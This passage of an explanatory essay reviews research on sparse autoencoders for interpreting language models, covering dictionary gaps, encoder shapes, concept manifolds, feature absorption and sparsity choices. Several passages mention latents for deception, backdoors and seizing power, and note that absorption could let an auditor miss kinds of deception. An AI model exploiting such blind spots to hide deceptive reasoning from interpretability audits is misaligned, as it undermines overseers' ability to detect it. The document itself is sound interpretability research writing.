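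| Search method | Mostly prompts about topics of interest | Latents on other topics are less likely to come to light |

The team chose the loss partly by judging how readable the resulting latents were. They also tried a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values. It did better on their numerical measures, but they counted it as unsuccessful because the latents were less interpretable, for reasons they couldn't explain. Choosing a loss this way is sensible for building a readable dictionary, but it is a problem if someone later cites the dictionary as evidence that the network's concepts are readable.

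Human concepts had the most direct influence on the search for safety-related latents. Nobody could inspect 34 million latents, so the researchers wrote prompts about a topic and looked at which latents were most active. They often added contrasting prompts to exclude latents active for unrelated reasons. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, for example about "AIs pretending to be good". To find a latent for unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on the latents' activity for labelled examples of secure and vulnerable code. The classifier is much like a probe, except that it chooses among directions the SAE has already learned.

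These searches found latents for backdoors in code, biological weapons, flattery and biding one's time, among many others. The dictionary was already complete, so the prompts didn't create these latents, but the searches did affect which ones were reported. A reader who sees a long list of latents about deception and seizing power may conclude that these ideas are especially prominent in Claude, when the list mainly reflects what a company concerned with AI safety looked for. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of such latents, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

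In another search, the researchers asked Claude questions about itself and removed the latents that were also active for a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones about robots, destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts. Much can depend on the comparison, and a question about a person or another piece of software might well have left a different set.

Even so, the dictionary may add something that the prompts alone do not. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a latent had worked and tried to get the same effect without the SAE. They subtracted the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and steered with the difference. This worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. The test favours the SAE, because the researchers picked cases where it had already succeeded and gave the other method only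 one or two examples of each kind. They acknowledge that with more data, methods without an SAE may work as well or better.

### London boroughs and rare elements

Templeton and colleagues also looked for gaps in their dictionaries. They gave Claude a phrase that named something, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the thing named.

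"Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even in its largest dictionary. Claude could list all the boroughs and name streets in many of them, so the model clearly had information about the boroughs without latents. Chemical elements mentioned frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not.

The researchers then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every group, the more often a name appeared in the text, the more likely it was to have a latent. This likelihood passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. The rest were dead, meaning they were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest,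 which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. A concept that appears once in 8 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. One that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

Rare concepts drop out because SAE training minimises the average loss over all tokens. The value of a latent is therefore roughly p × g, where p is the share of tokens on which it helps and g is how much it lowers the loss each time. For example, a latent for commas in legal documents might help on one token in 10,000 and lower the loss by 0.01 each time, which gives it a value of 0.000001. A latent for a rare element might lower the loss by 1, a hundred times as much, but help on only one token in 100 million. Its value is 0.00000001, a hundredth of the comma latent's, so training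 favours the comma latent if there is room for only one of them.

The SAE can also approximate a rare concept with more common latents, which makes g smaller. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. The information is then still in the decomposition, but a researcher looking for a single latent won't find it. Rare concepts also provide few examples to learn from. The SAEs for the one-layer model trained on 8 billion activations, which would include only about eight examples of a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

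So whoever chooses the text influences which concepts get a latent. This could be serious if a dictionary is meant to reveal dangerous behaviour, because the relevant concept may be rare in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues can't say how much the gaps are due to the SAE and how much to Claude, which learned from similar text and may also represent rare concepts less distinctly. But Claude can name the missing boroughs, which suggests that at least some of the gaps come from the SAE.

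Testing the dictionary for gaps requires a separate list of concepts to check it against. The researchers could tell that the dictionary had no features for some boroughs because boroughs have names. If Claude has concepts that people have no words for, this test can't show how many of them the dictionary lacks.

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. Finding the rest with the same methods would take much more computing power than training the model. They also suspect that many features are spread over several layers, so an SAE for one layer may capture only part of each.

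### Anthropic's work since 2024

Anthropic still uses SAEs, but it has added methods that deal with some of these problems. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the team's posts, shows the order in which they appeared. In October 2024 the team introduced crosscoders, which are related to SAEs and designed to find consistent features across layers. In March 2025 it published a method for tracing the steps a model takes in response to a single prompt. In October 2025 it described a counting task in which the model uses manifolds, continuous curved shapes in activation space that are hard to describe as a set of separate directions.

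Preliminary work in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* shows that a latent's label can be misleading. Two latents were both most active on text about the colour green, and both made words related to green more likely. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer from green to red. Suppressing the second had no effect, because it was mainly about the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

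The team collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike in this way, where only one in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely they were to be the effective one. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the text on which each latent was most active, and 0.355 with information about which later latents each one influences and which output tokens it makes more likely. The team chose difficult groups deliberately, so the typical label is probably more reliable than these scores suggest. Still, the text that activates a latent may reveal little about what the latent does.

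A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June called SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety but said that many latents are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words. The team proposed averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. They tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from another company. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

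Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged SAE's latents as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. Averaging makes it easier to find what an auditor cares about, but it loses details that the network may also use.

Another recent method uses language models instead of a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. According to Anthropic, the training score depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Nobody supplies the correct descriptions, so the method is unsupervised in the same sense as an SAE.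 However, it expresses everything in human language from the start, so concepts that have no words may be hard for it to describe.

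## The shapes that each kind of sparse autoencoder can find

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet all used the same design, in which the encoder applies ReLU. Other designs replace ReLU with a different function, and they often reach similar reconstruction errors. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the designs still aren't interchangeable, because each can isolate a concept only if the concept's activations occupy a region of a certain shape.

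### Encoders as projections

Write v for W(x − b) + c, the vector to which an SAE's encoder applies ReLU or another function to get the code f. Hindupur and colleagues show that in the common designs this function amounts to finding the point closest to v in some set S:

f = the member of S that minimises ‖f − v‖²

This is a projection onto S, and the designs differ in which vectors S contains. Suppose there are four latents and v = (3, −1, 0.5, 2).

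- With ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. The closest one is (3, 0, 0.5, 2).
- With TopK, vectors in S may also have at most k non-zero entries. For k = 1, the closest one is (3, 0, 0, 0).
- JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold θ to zero and leaves the others alone. With θ = 1, it gives (3, 0, 0, 2). This takes two projections. ReLU applied to v − θ gives (2, 0, 0, 1), and a projection onto the corners of a cube then picks out the two active entries, to which θ is added back.

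Each latent is active in some region of activation space, which corresponds to a biological neuron's receptive field. For a latent to stand for exactly one concept, its region must contain all the activations that show the concept and no others. An encoder limits the shapes these regions can take, so choosing one means making an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts.

With ReLU, a latent is active when w · x is above a fixed value, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Both designs assume that a single flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others.

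With TopK, a latent is active when its entry is among the k largest, so the region where it is active also depends on the other latents. If we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles every entry of v and leaves their order unchanged, so only the activation's direction determines which latents are active. TopK can therefore separate concepts that point in different directions, but not two concepts that share a direction and differ in strength. Using the same limit on active latents for every input also amounts to assuming that all concepts are equally complex.

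### Clusters that the encoders missed

Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption of flat boundaries on artificial two-dimensional data. They placed six round clusters of points, each representing a concept, around the origin, 60 degrees apart and at distances alternating between 1 and 3. They then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the points.

The inner clusters are hard for ReLU because a ReLU latent that is active on one of them must also be active on an outer cluster. If one inner cluster is at (1, 0), the outer clusters are at (1.5, 2.6), (1.5, −2.6) and (−3, 0), and the inner cluster lies inside the triangle they form. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line, and any side that contains a point inside a triangle also contains at least one of the triangle's corners.

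The researchers scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of the cluster that activates the latent with the share of the latent's activity that falls within the cluster. A perfect latent scores 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for an outer cluster but never above 0.5 for an inner one, which is the score a latent would get if it covered the whole cluster and two others of the same size. TopK's latents did rather poorly on both kinds, although its single best latent picked out an outer cluster well.

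All the designs had similar reconstruction errors. TopK had the lowest error at high values of k, because it used two latents at right angles as coordinates for the plane. Those two latents reconstruct every point but don't correspond to any of the six clusters, so a researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have picked one that found none of the concepts.

Another test represented five concepts as clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with points that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 independent directions respectively. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. An SAE with k = 8 would therefore describe the 6-dimensional cluster well and the other four badly. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them, though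 at higher values of L0 the same latents were often active for several clusters.

### SpaDE and its own assumption

The researchers then designed the Sparsemax Distance Encoder (SpaDE) for concepts with both properties. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by −λ, where λ is a learned positive number, and projects the result onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1.

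With two latents, the first entry of the code is (1 + λ(d₂ − d₁))/2, clipped to the range 0 to 1, where d₁ and d₂ are the squared distances from the activation to the two prototypes. If λ = 1, d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 0.6, the code is (0.7, 0.3). If the second prototype is much further away than the first, the code is (1, 0). Each latent is therefore active only in a limited area around its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary between activations.

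SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters. In the other test, with one setting, the number of latents it used for each of the five clusters almost exactly matched the cluster's number of dimensions. These results are expected because the researchers built both the data and the encoder around the same two properties. The experiments show that a mismatch between the encoder and the data can hide a concept, but not how often this happens in a real network.

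They then tested real activations from a small language model, which they trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, treating parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents again scored 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower and did best at a different sparsity level for each part of speech. The comparison gave the other designs an advantage, because the researchers tried a range of settings for them and reported the best results, but ran SpaDE with settings carried over from the artificial clusters.

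They also applied all four designs to DINOv2, an image network, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the latent with the highest F1 score in every class, and the score reached 1 for some classes, including tench (a fish) and gas pumps. It also had latents for hands, fins and dogs' snouts. F1 scores measure agreement with human categories, so they don't show whether SpaDE found the network's own concepts or just ones that match the labels.

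| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat cut separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In a range of directions | Concepts differ in direction and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Concepts lie at a distance from each other |

SpaDE's assumption can also fail. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a SpaDE with nine latents could place a prototype at each combination of colour and shape and get zero error. Its training penalty, which grows with each active latent's distance from the activation, would also be zero. It would then have a latent for red circles but none for red or for circles.

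Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised. They also acknowledge that they studied only concepts that exclude each other, which is a serious limitation for language models because the case for SAEs rests on the idea that an activation combines several features at once. Hindupur and colleagues recommend choosing a design based on what researchers know about how the network arranges its concepts, and don't claim that SpaDE is the best design.

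### Years and days of the week

Some concepts come in degrees or in a natural order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran sentences that differed only in a day, a temperature, a colour or a similar quantity through Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The activations for each quantity lay along a smooth curve or surface. The days of the week, for example, formed a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output also changed gradually, so the model seems to use the curve.

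An SAE can represent a curve in several ways. The simplest is to use a small, fixed group of latents as coordinates, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. A circle needs two dimensions, so a few latents could describe every point on it by how strongly each is active. The SAE can also cover the curve with many latents that are each active on a short stretch, which they call tiling. They call the case in between dilution, where many overlapping latents together represent the curve and no small group describes all of it.

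They trained five designs of SAE on the model's activations and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupied, which showed that on average the SAEs were diluting the curves. In a test with known artificial shapes, TopK came closest to capture when k was around 4, similar to the shapes' small number of dimensions, and did worse at lower and higher values.

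To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Someone browsing such a dictionary might find a latent for years ending in 9 and another for the 1980s and report them as separate concepts. The labels would not show that 1989 and 1990 are neighbours on the same curve, because the two years share neither a last digit nor a decade. An experimenter who raised one of these latents to steer the model could also push the activation off the curve, into a region the model does not normally use.

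The last-digit latents may still reflect something in the model, though we can't tell from the dictionary alone. Each is active on every tenth year rather than on a single stretch of the timeline, so the model may represent how a year is written as well as when it was.

The SAE's design also affects where the pieces begin and end. Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent was most active at each point around the loop of weekdays. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle, while the SAE with the ordinary sparsity penalty divided it with flat cuts. Hindupur and colleagues had predicted these shapes, and this time they appeared in a large language model.

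### Why more latents go to the same curve

The sparsity penalty itself can encourage tiling. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE has four unit-length atoms at right angles. Reconstructing an activation halfway between two atoms takes about 0.71 of each, a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced atoms, the total at the halfway point is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Each additional atom lowers the penalty a little, although the circle spans only two dimensions.

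Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that SAEs trained on such a circle do tile it in this way. Their concern is that latents spent on a common curve are no longer available for rarer features. To study this, they assumed that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by an SAE with N latents grows only in proportion to

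N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, making the dictionary ten times as wide gives only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has measured α or β for a real network. They also found that when the artificial activations varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and didn't tile the shape. If real features vary in strength in a similar way, curves may take up far fewer latents than the simulation without this variation suggests.

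### Putting the pieces back together

Since the pieces of a curve are spread over many latents, Bhalla and colleagues tried to find out which latents belong together. Comparing the directions of the atoms doesn't work well, because latents for two distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. They looked instead at which latents are active together, using a model that physicists developed to describe magnets, the Ising model. It records each latent as s = 1 when active and s = −1 when inactive, and gives a pattern of activity the probability

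P(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. J_ij measures how strongly two latents are linked once the model has taken the others into account. Latents that jointly describe a curve tend to be active together, so J is positive. Latents that tile it tend to exclude each other, so J is negative. Either way, a value far from zero suggests that the two belong to the same group.

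The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, although nobody had specified these concepts in advance. It also found a group the researchers hadn't known about, which tracked how much uncertainty or measurement error a scientific text expressed. The result is promising, but their direct comparison of ways to link latents used only three known curves, with three latents each. They call recovery after the fact "a workaround, not a solution", and describe it as possible but unreliable because overlapping latents blur the pattern.

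### Treating each token separately

All these designs also make an assumption about time. The SAE loss is a sum over tokens, and the encoder handles each token's activation on its own. You could shuffle all the tokens in the training data without changing the total. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as a statement about probability. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes when, before seeing any activations, one assumes

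P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where z_t is the code for token t and R is the sparsity penalty. Because each token has its own separate factor, the formula treats the codes as independent. It also assumes that the typical number of active latents is the same at the beginning of a text as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues found that activations in two language models occupied more and more dimensions as a text went on. The activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

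Temporal Feature Analysis, a proposed alternative to standard SAEs, splits each activation into two parts. An attention module, which combines information from earlier tokens, produces the part predictable from context, and an ordinary SAE encoder describes what is new. The method was trained alongside standard SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On web text, its reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as that of the best standard SAE.

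Readers of the sentence "The old man the boat" first take "man" as a noun, but it is the verb. When the researchers grouped the words by the similarity of their codes, the standard SAE's groups matched the misleading reading, while the predictable part's groups matched the correct one. They also gave the model a random walk through a small network of words such as "apple" and "car", where only the order of the words revealed which were connected. The predictable part showed the layout of the network clearly, while the SAE codes showed it only partly. Swapping in the predictable code for a different word changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of nine words, and no other code could do this for any of them.

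Standard SAEs represent some context, though less well than they represent novelty. Each activation already contains information from earlier tokens, and a latent can be active on many tokens in a row. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the standard SAEs' codes scored about 0.36 against the slowly changing part of the activations and 0.54 against the quickly changing part. The predictable part scored 0.75 against the slowly changing part, though that is partly by design.

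The new method's predictable part makes up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, but it has no sparsity constraint, so researchers can't go through it one readable latent at a time. The method also still assumes that the new information in each token is independent of what came before, which its designers admit may be false. The predictable part came to dominate in the middle of Llama but not in a deeper layer, and the designers suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers better.

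### What the reconstruction leaves out

If an SAE's assumptions don't fit the activations, some of the mismatch may end up in its reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this error for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. If the error were random noise, the activation wouldn't help to predict it.

A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. A linear function explained even more of the variation in the error's size, between 70% and 95%. Wider SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as narrower ones, so the SAEs were systematically missing the same things.

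Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part contains features that a wider dictionary could still learn. The nonlinear part looks harder to remove. In the middle layers they studied, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries got wider at fixed sparsity, although it shrank slightly in some other layers. When they trained a new SAE on each part, 59% of the variance in the nonlinear part remained unexplained, compared with 54% in the linear part, and the latents from the nonlinear part were a little harder to interpret. Both differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features.

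Adding either part of the error back to the SAE's output improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the missing information matters to the model. To reduce the error, the researchers tried a slower and more powerful way of computing the codes, which lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. They also tried using the outputs of SAEs for earlier components of the model, which could predict up to about 10% of the total error. These results show that making dictionaries wider may not be enough, but they don't show that the nonlinear part consists of curves or information about context.

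### Can a wrong assumption still be useful?

An SAE can still be useful when its assumption is wrong. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its codes must preserve the shape of those activations, even if that shape is hard to see in individual latents. A set of short straight lines can trace a curve closely enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a text mentions Wednesday can use a Wednesday latent even though the model places the days of the week on a loop.

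This is a good defence of SAEs as tools, but it doesn't show that their latents are the network's own concepts. In the experiment with six clusters, SAEs with similar reconstruction errors divided the same points in different ways, and the one with the lowest error found none of the clusters. Good reconstruction shows that the code keeps the information, but the code may still divide it differently from the network. The defence also covers only what the SAE reconstructs, and the reconstruction error contains information that affects the model's predictions.

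Choosing a better assumption requires some idea of what the network's concepts look like. Bhalla and colleagues found most of their curves by writing sentences about days, temperatures and colours, which people already know to be ordered. Researchers who design an SAE to find loops and curves need a list of shapes instead of a list of concepts. They could miss a shape that nobody has thought of, just as researchers using probes can miss a concept that isn't on their list.

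## First-letter latents in Gemma

It is hard to show that an SAE misrepresents a concept when nobody knows which concepts the network has. The first letter of a word is a good test because anyone can check the answer, and language models can often name it even though they receive each token as a single unit, not a string of letters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track first letters in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They found latents that seemed to represent particular letters but did not activate on some of the words beginning with those letters.

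### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. They gave the model a few solved examples followed by an unfinished line such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation at the word being spelled. They then trained linear probes on these activations to recognise each first letter, and tested them on held-out words. The probes served as the reference because if a probe can identify from an activation that a word starts with S, the activation contains information that an SAE could capture.

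For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One or two latents usually stood out clearly from the rest, so the SAEs had learned first-letter latents without being trained to. But no SAE's latents classified the words as well as the probes did.

In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT", was active instead.

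Latent 1085 also carried information about the letter. Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). This was about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but latent 1085's activation was about five times as strong, so the two latents contributed roughly equal amounts of the "starts with S" direction. The researchers then switched off the latents one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell compared with its average score for the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, which almost disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from its atom before switching it off.

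This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the "starts with S" direction when it spells "short". Chanin and colleagues call the problem feature absorption. The latent for a specific concept absorbs the direction of a more general one, and the general latent does not activate when the specific one does.

They distinguish absorption from ordinary feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, like the base64 latents in Anthropic's one-layer model. In Gemma, they found a split between one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Splitting needn't mislead anyone, since both latents are easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice, because someone who inspects the strongest examples for latent 6510 will see a list of words starting with S and nothing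 to suggest that "short" is missing. If the latent stood for deception instead of a letter, an auditor who relied on it could miss particular kinds of deception.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. This rate probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is only weakly active or where several latents share the letter's direction. The method also works only up to layer 17, because after that Gemma has moved the information about the letter to a later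 token.

Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on two other small models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later used the same approach on an SAE for Gemma's layer 12 with about 65,000 latents, of which an average of 40 were active per token. The absorption rate was 0.49, so by this measure the first-letter latents failed to activate on about half of the words they should have.

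### Why the loss rewards absorption

A two-dimensional example shows why training produces these gaps. Let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and "is the word 'short'" be (0, 1). The word "short" then has the activation (1, 1), and any other word starting with S has (1, 0).

The true dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). An absorbing dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces the other atom with one of length one along (1, 1), which is (0.71, 0.71). Both rebuild every word exactly, with these codes:

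| Word | Code, true dictionary | Total | Code, absorbing dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

As with the red circle, the combined atom gives the smaller total, so the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss. It also uses one latent for "short" where the true dictionary uses two. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce these codes. For the first latent, it only has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short".

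Absorption needs no extra latents, unlike combining colours and shapes. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE never has to reconstruct (0, 1) on its own and can drop that atom without losing anything.

Training can move gradually from one dictionary to the other, because each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty. For example, if the second atom points only partly towards "starts with S", along (0.5, 1), the total for "short" is 1.62. Absorption also happens with TopK, which has no penalty. With k = 1, the true dictionary can rebuild only half of "short", leaving a squared error of 1, while the absorbing dictionary has no error.

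Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for atoms of any length, where the total falls from 2 to 1. They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another run, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent was weakly active at full strength and inactive at three quarters strength. These experiments suggest that more data or longer training won't prevent absorption, because absorption reduces the loss that the SAE is trained to minimize.

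### Too few active latents

Researchers usually treat the sparsity level, L0, as a trade-off between a simpler description, which needs fewer active latents, and a smaller error, which needs more. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that most SAEs in use have an L0 below it.

The researchers made artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The researchers also built an SAE directly from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the same L0. Someone who compared the two in the usual way, by their error at equal sparsity, would therefore have rejected the SAE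 with the true features.

An example with two features shows how a wrong dictionary can have lower error than the true one. The features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1) are equally common, and only one latent may be active at a time. With the true atoms, the error is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. If the second atom tilts 31.7 degrees towards the first feature, the errors become about 0.11 and 0.28. The total falls from 1 to 0.38, although the tilted atom no longer matches either feature. The second feature occurs alone here, so this mixing is more general than absorption.

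Latents also mix features that rarely occur together, with the latent for one picking up a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Steering a model with such a latent would affect many features at once, which may be one reason steering with SAEs often disappoints.

They also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the true features and set L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct value of 2. Training moved the SAE away from the true features. An SAE that started with L0 too low didn't fully recover when L0 was raised later, but one that started with L0 too high did recover when it was lowered.

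Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the atoms overlap, since mixing the same features into many atoms makes them more alike. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

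The two measures agree, which is encouraging, but the researchers present the overlap as a way to rule out bad values rather than to find the best one. The overlap measure also relies on the true features being nearly at right angles to each other. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, low overlap may not indicate a correct dictionary.

In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below 200. The best L0 also differed between letters, and for rare letters such as z it was the lowest tested. These SAEs had a different design, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, there may be no single L0 that suits every concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this too, because at an L0 of 750 one of their SAEs seemed to have too many active latents for some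 concepts and too few for others.

### "Make sure" and "Einstein"

A researcher also has to choose the SAE's width, which is its number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some width yields the network's basic units, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). The team trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents.

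They compared the SAEs by a method they call stitching:

1. Take a latent from the larger SAE and add its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction.
2. If the error falls, the latent is novel, because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked.
3. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. Remove the similar latents from the smaller SAE and put the larger SAE's versions in their place.

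Trying every combination would take too long, so they counted a latent as novel if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's error rose from 2.70 on other tokens to 3.29 on tokens where this latent was active, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

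The other latents mostly represented the same information as the smaller SAE's latents, but more sparsely. Some resembled several of those latents at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see whether such latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a larger SAE instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each atom.

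The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the atom for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption would produce these first-letter parts, because it makes the atom for a particular word take in the direction for its initial letter.

Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation among the atoms. A meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse codes, and someone has to choose its width, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as the basic units than the latents they came from. The experiment shows that the large SAE's latents aren't atomic, but it doesn't identify the basic units.

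Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete list of basic units, and recommend trying several widths for each task. This is practical, but it leaves the user to decide how finely to divide the network's concepts. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no SAEs as wide as Anthropic's largest.

### Comparing SAEs with a dictionary made by hand

Another way to judge an SAE is to build a dictionary from concepts that researchers already know a model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". An earlier analysis had found that the model relies on which name appears once, which name appears twice, and which comes first.

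Their supervised dictionary has one vector for each possible value of these three attributes. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is

u = (average activation when the single name is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences)

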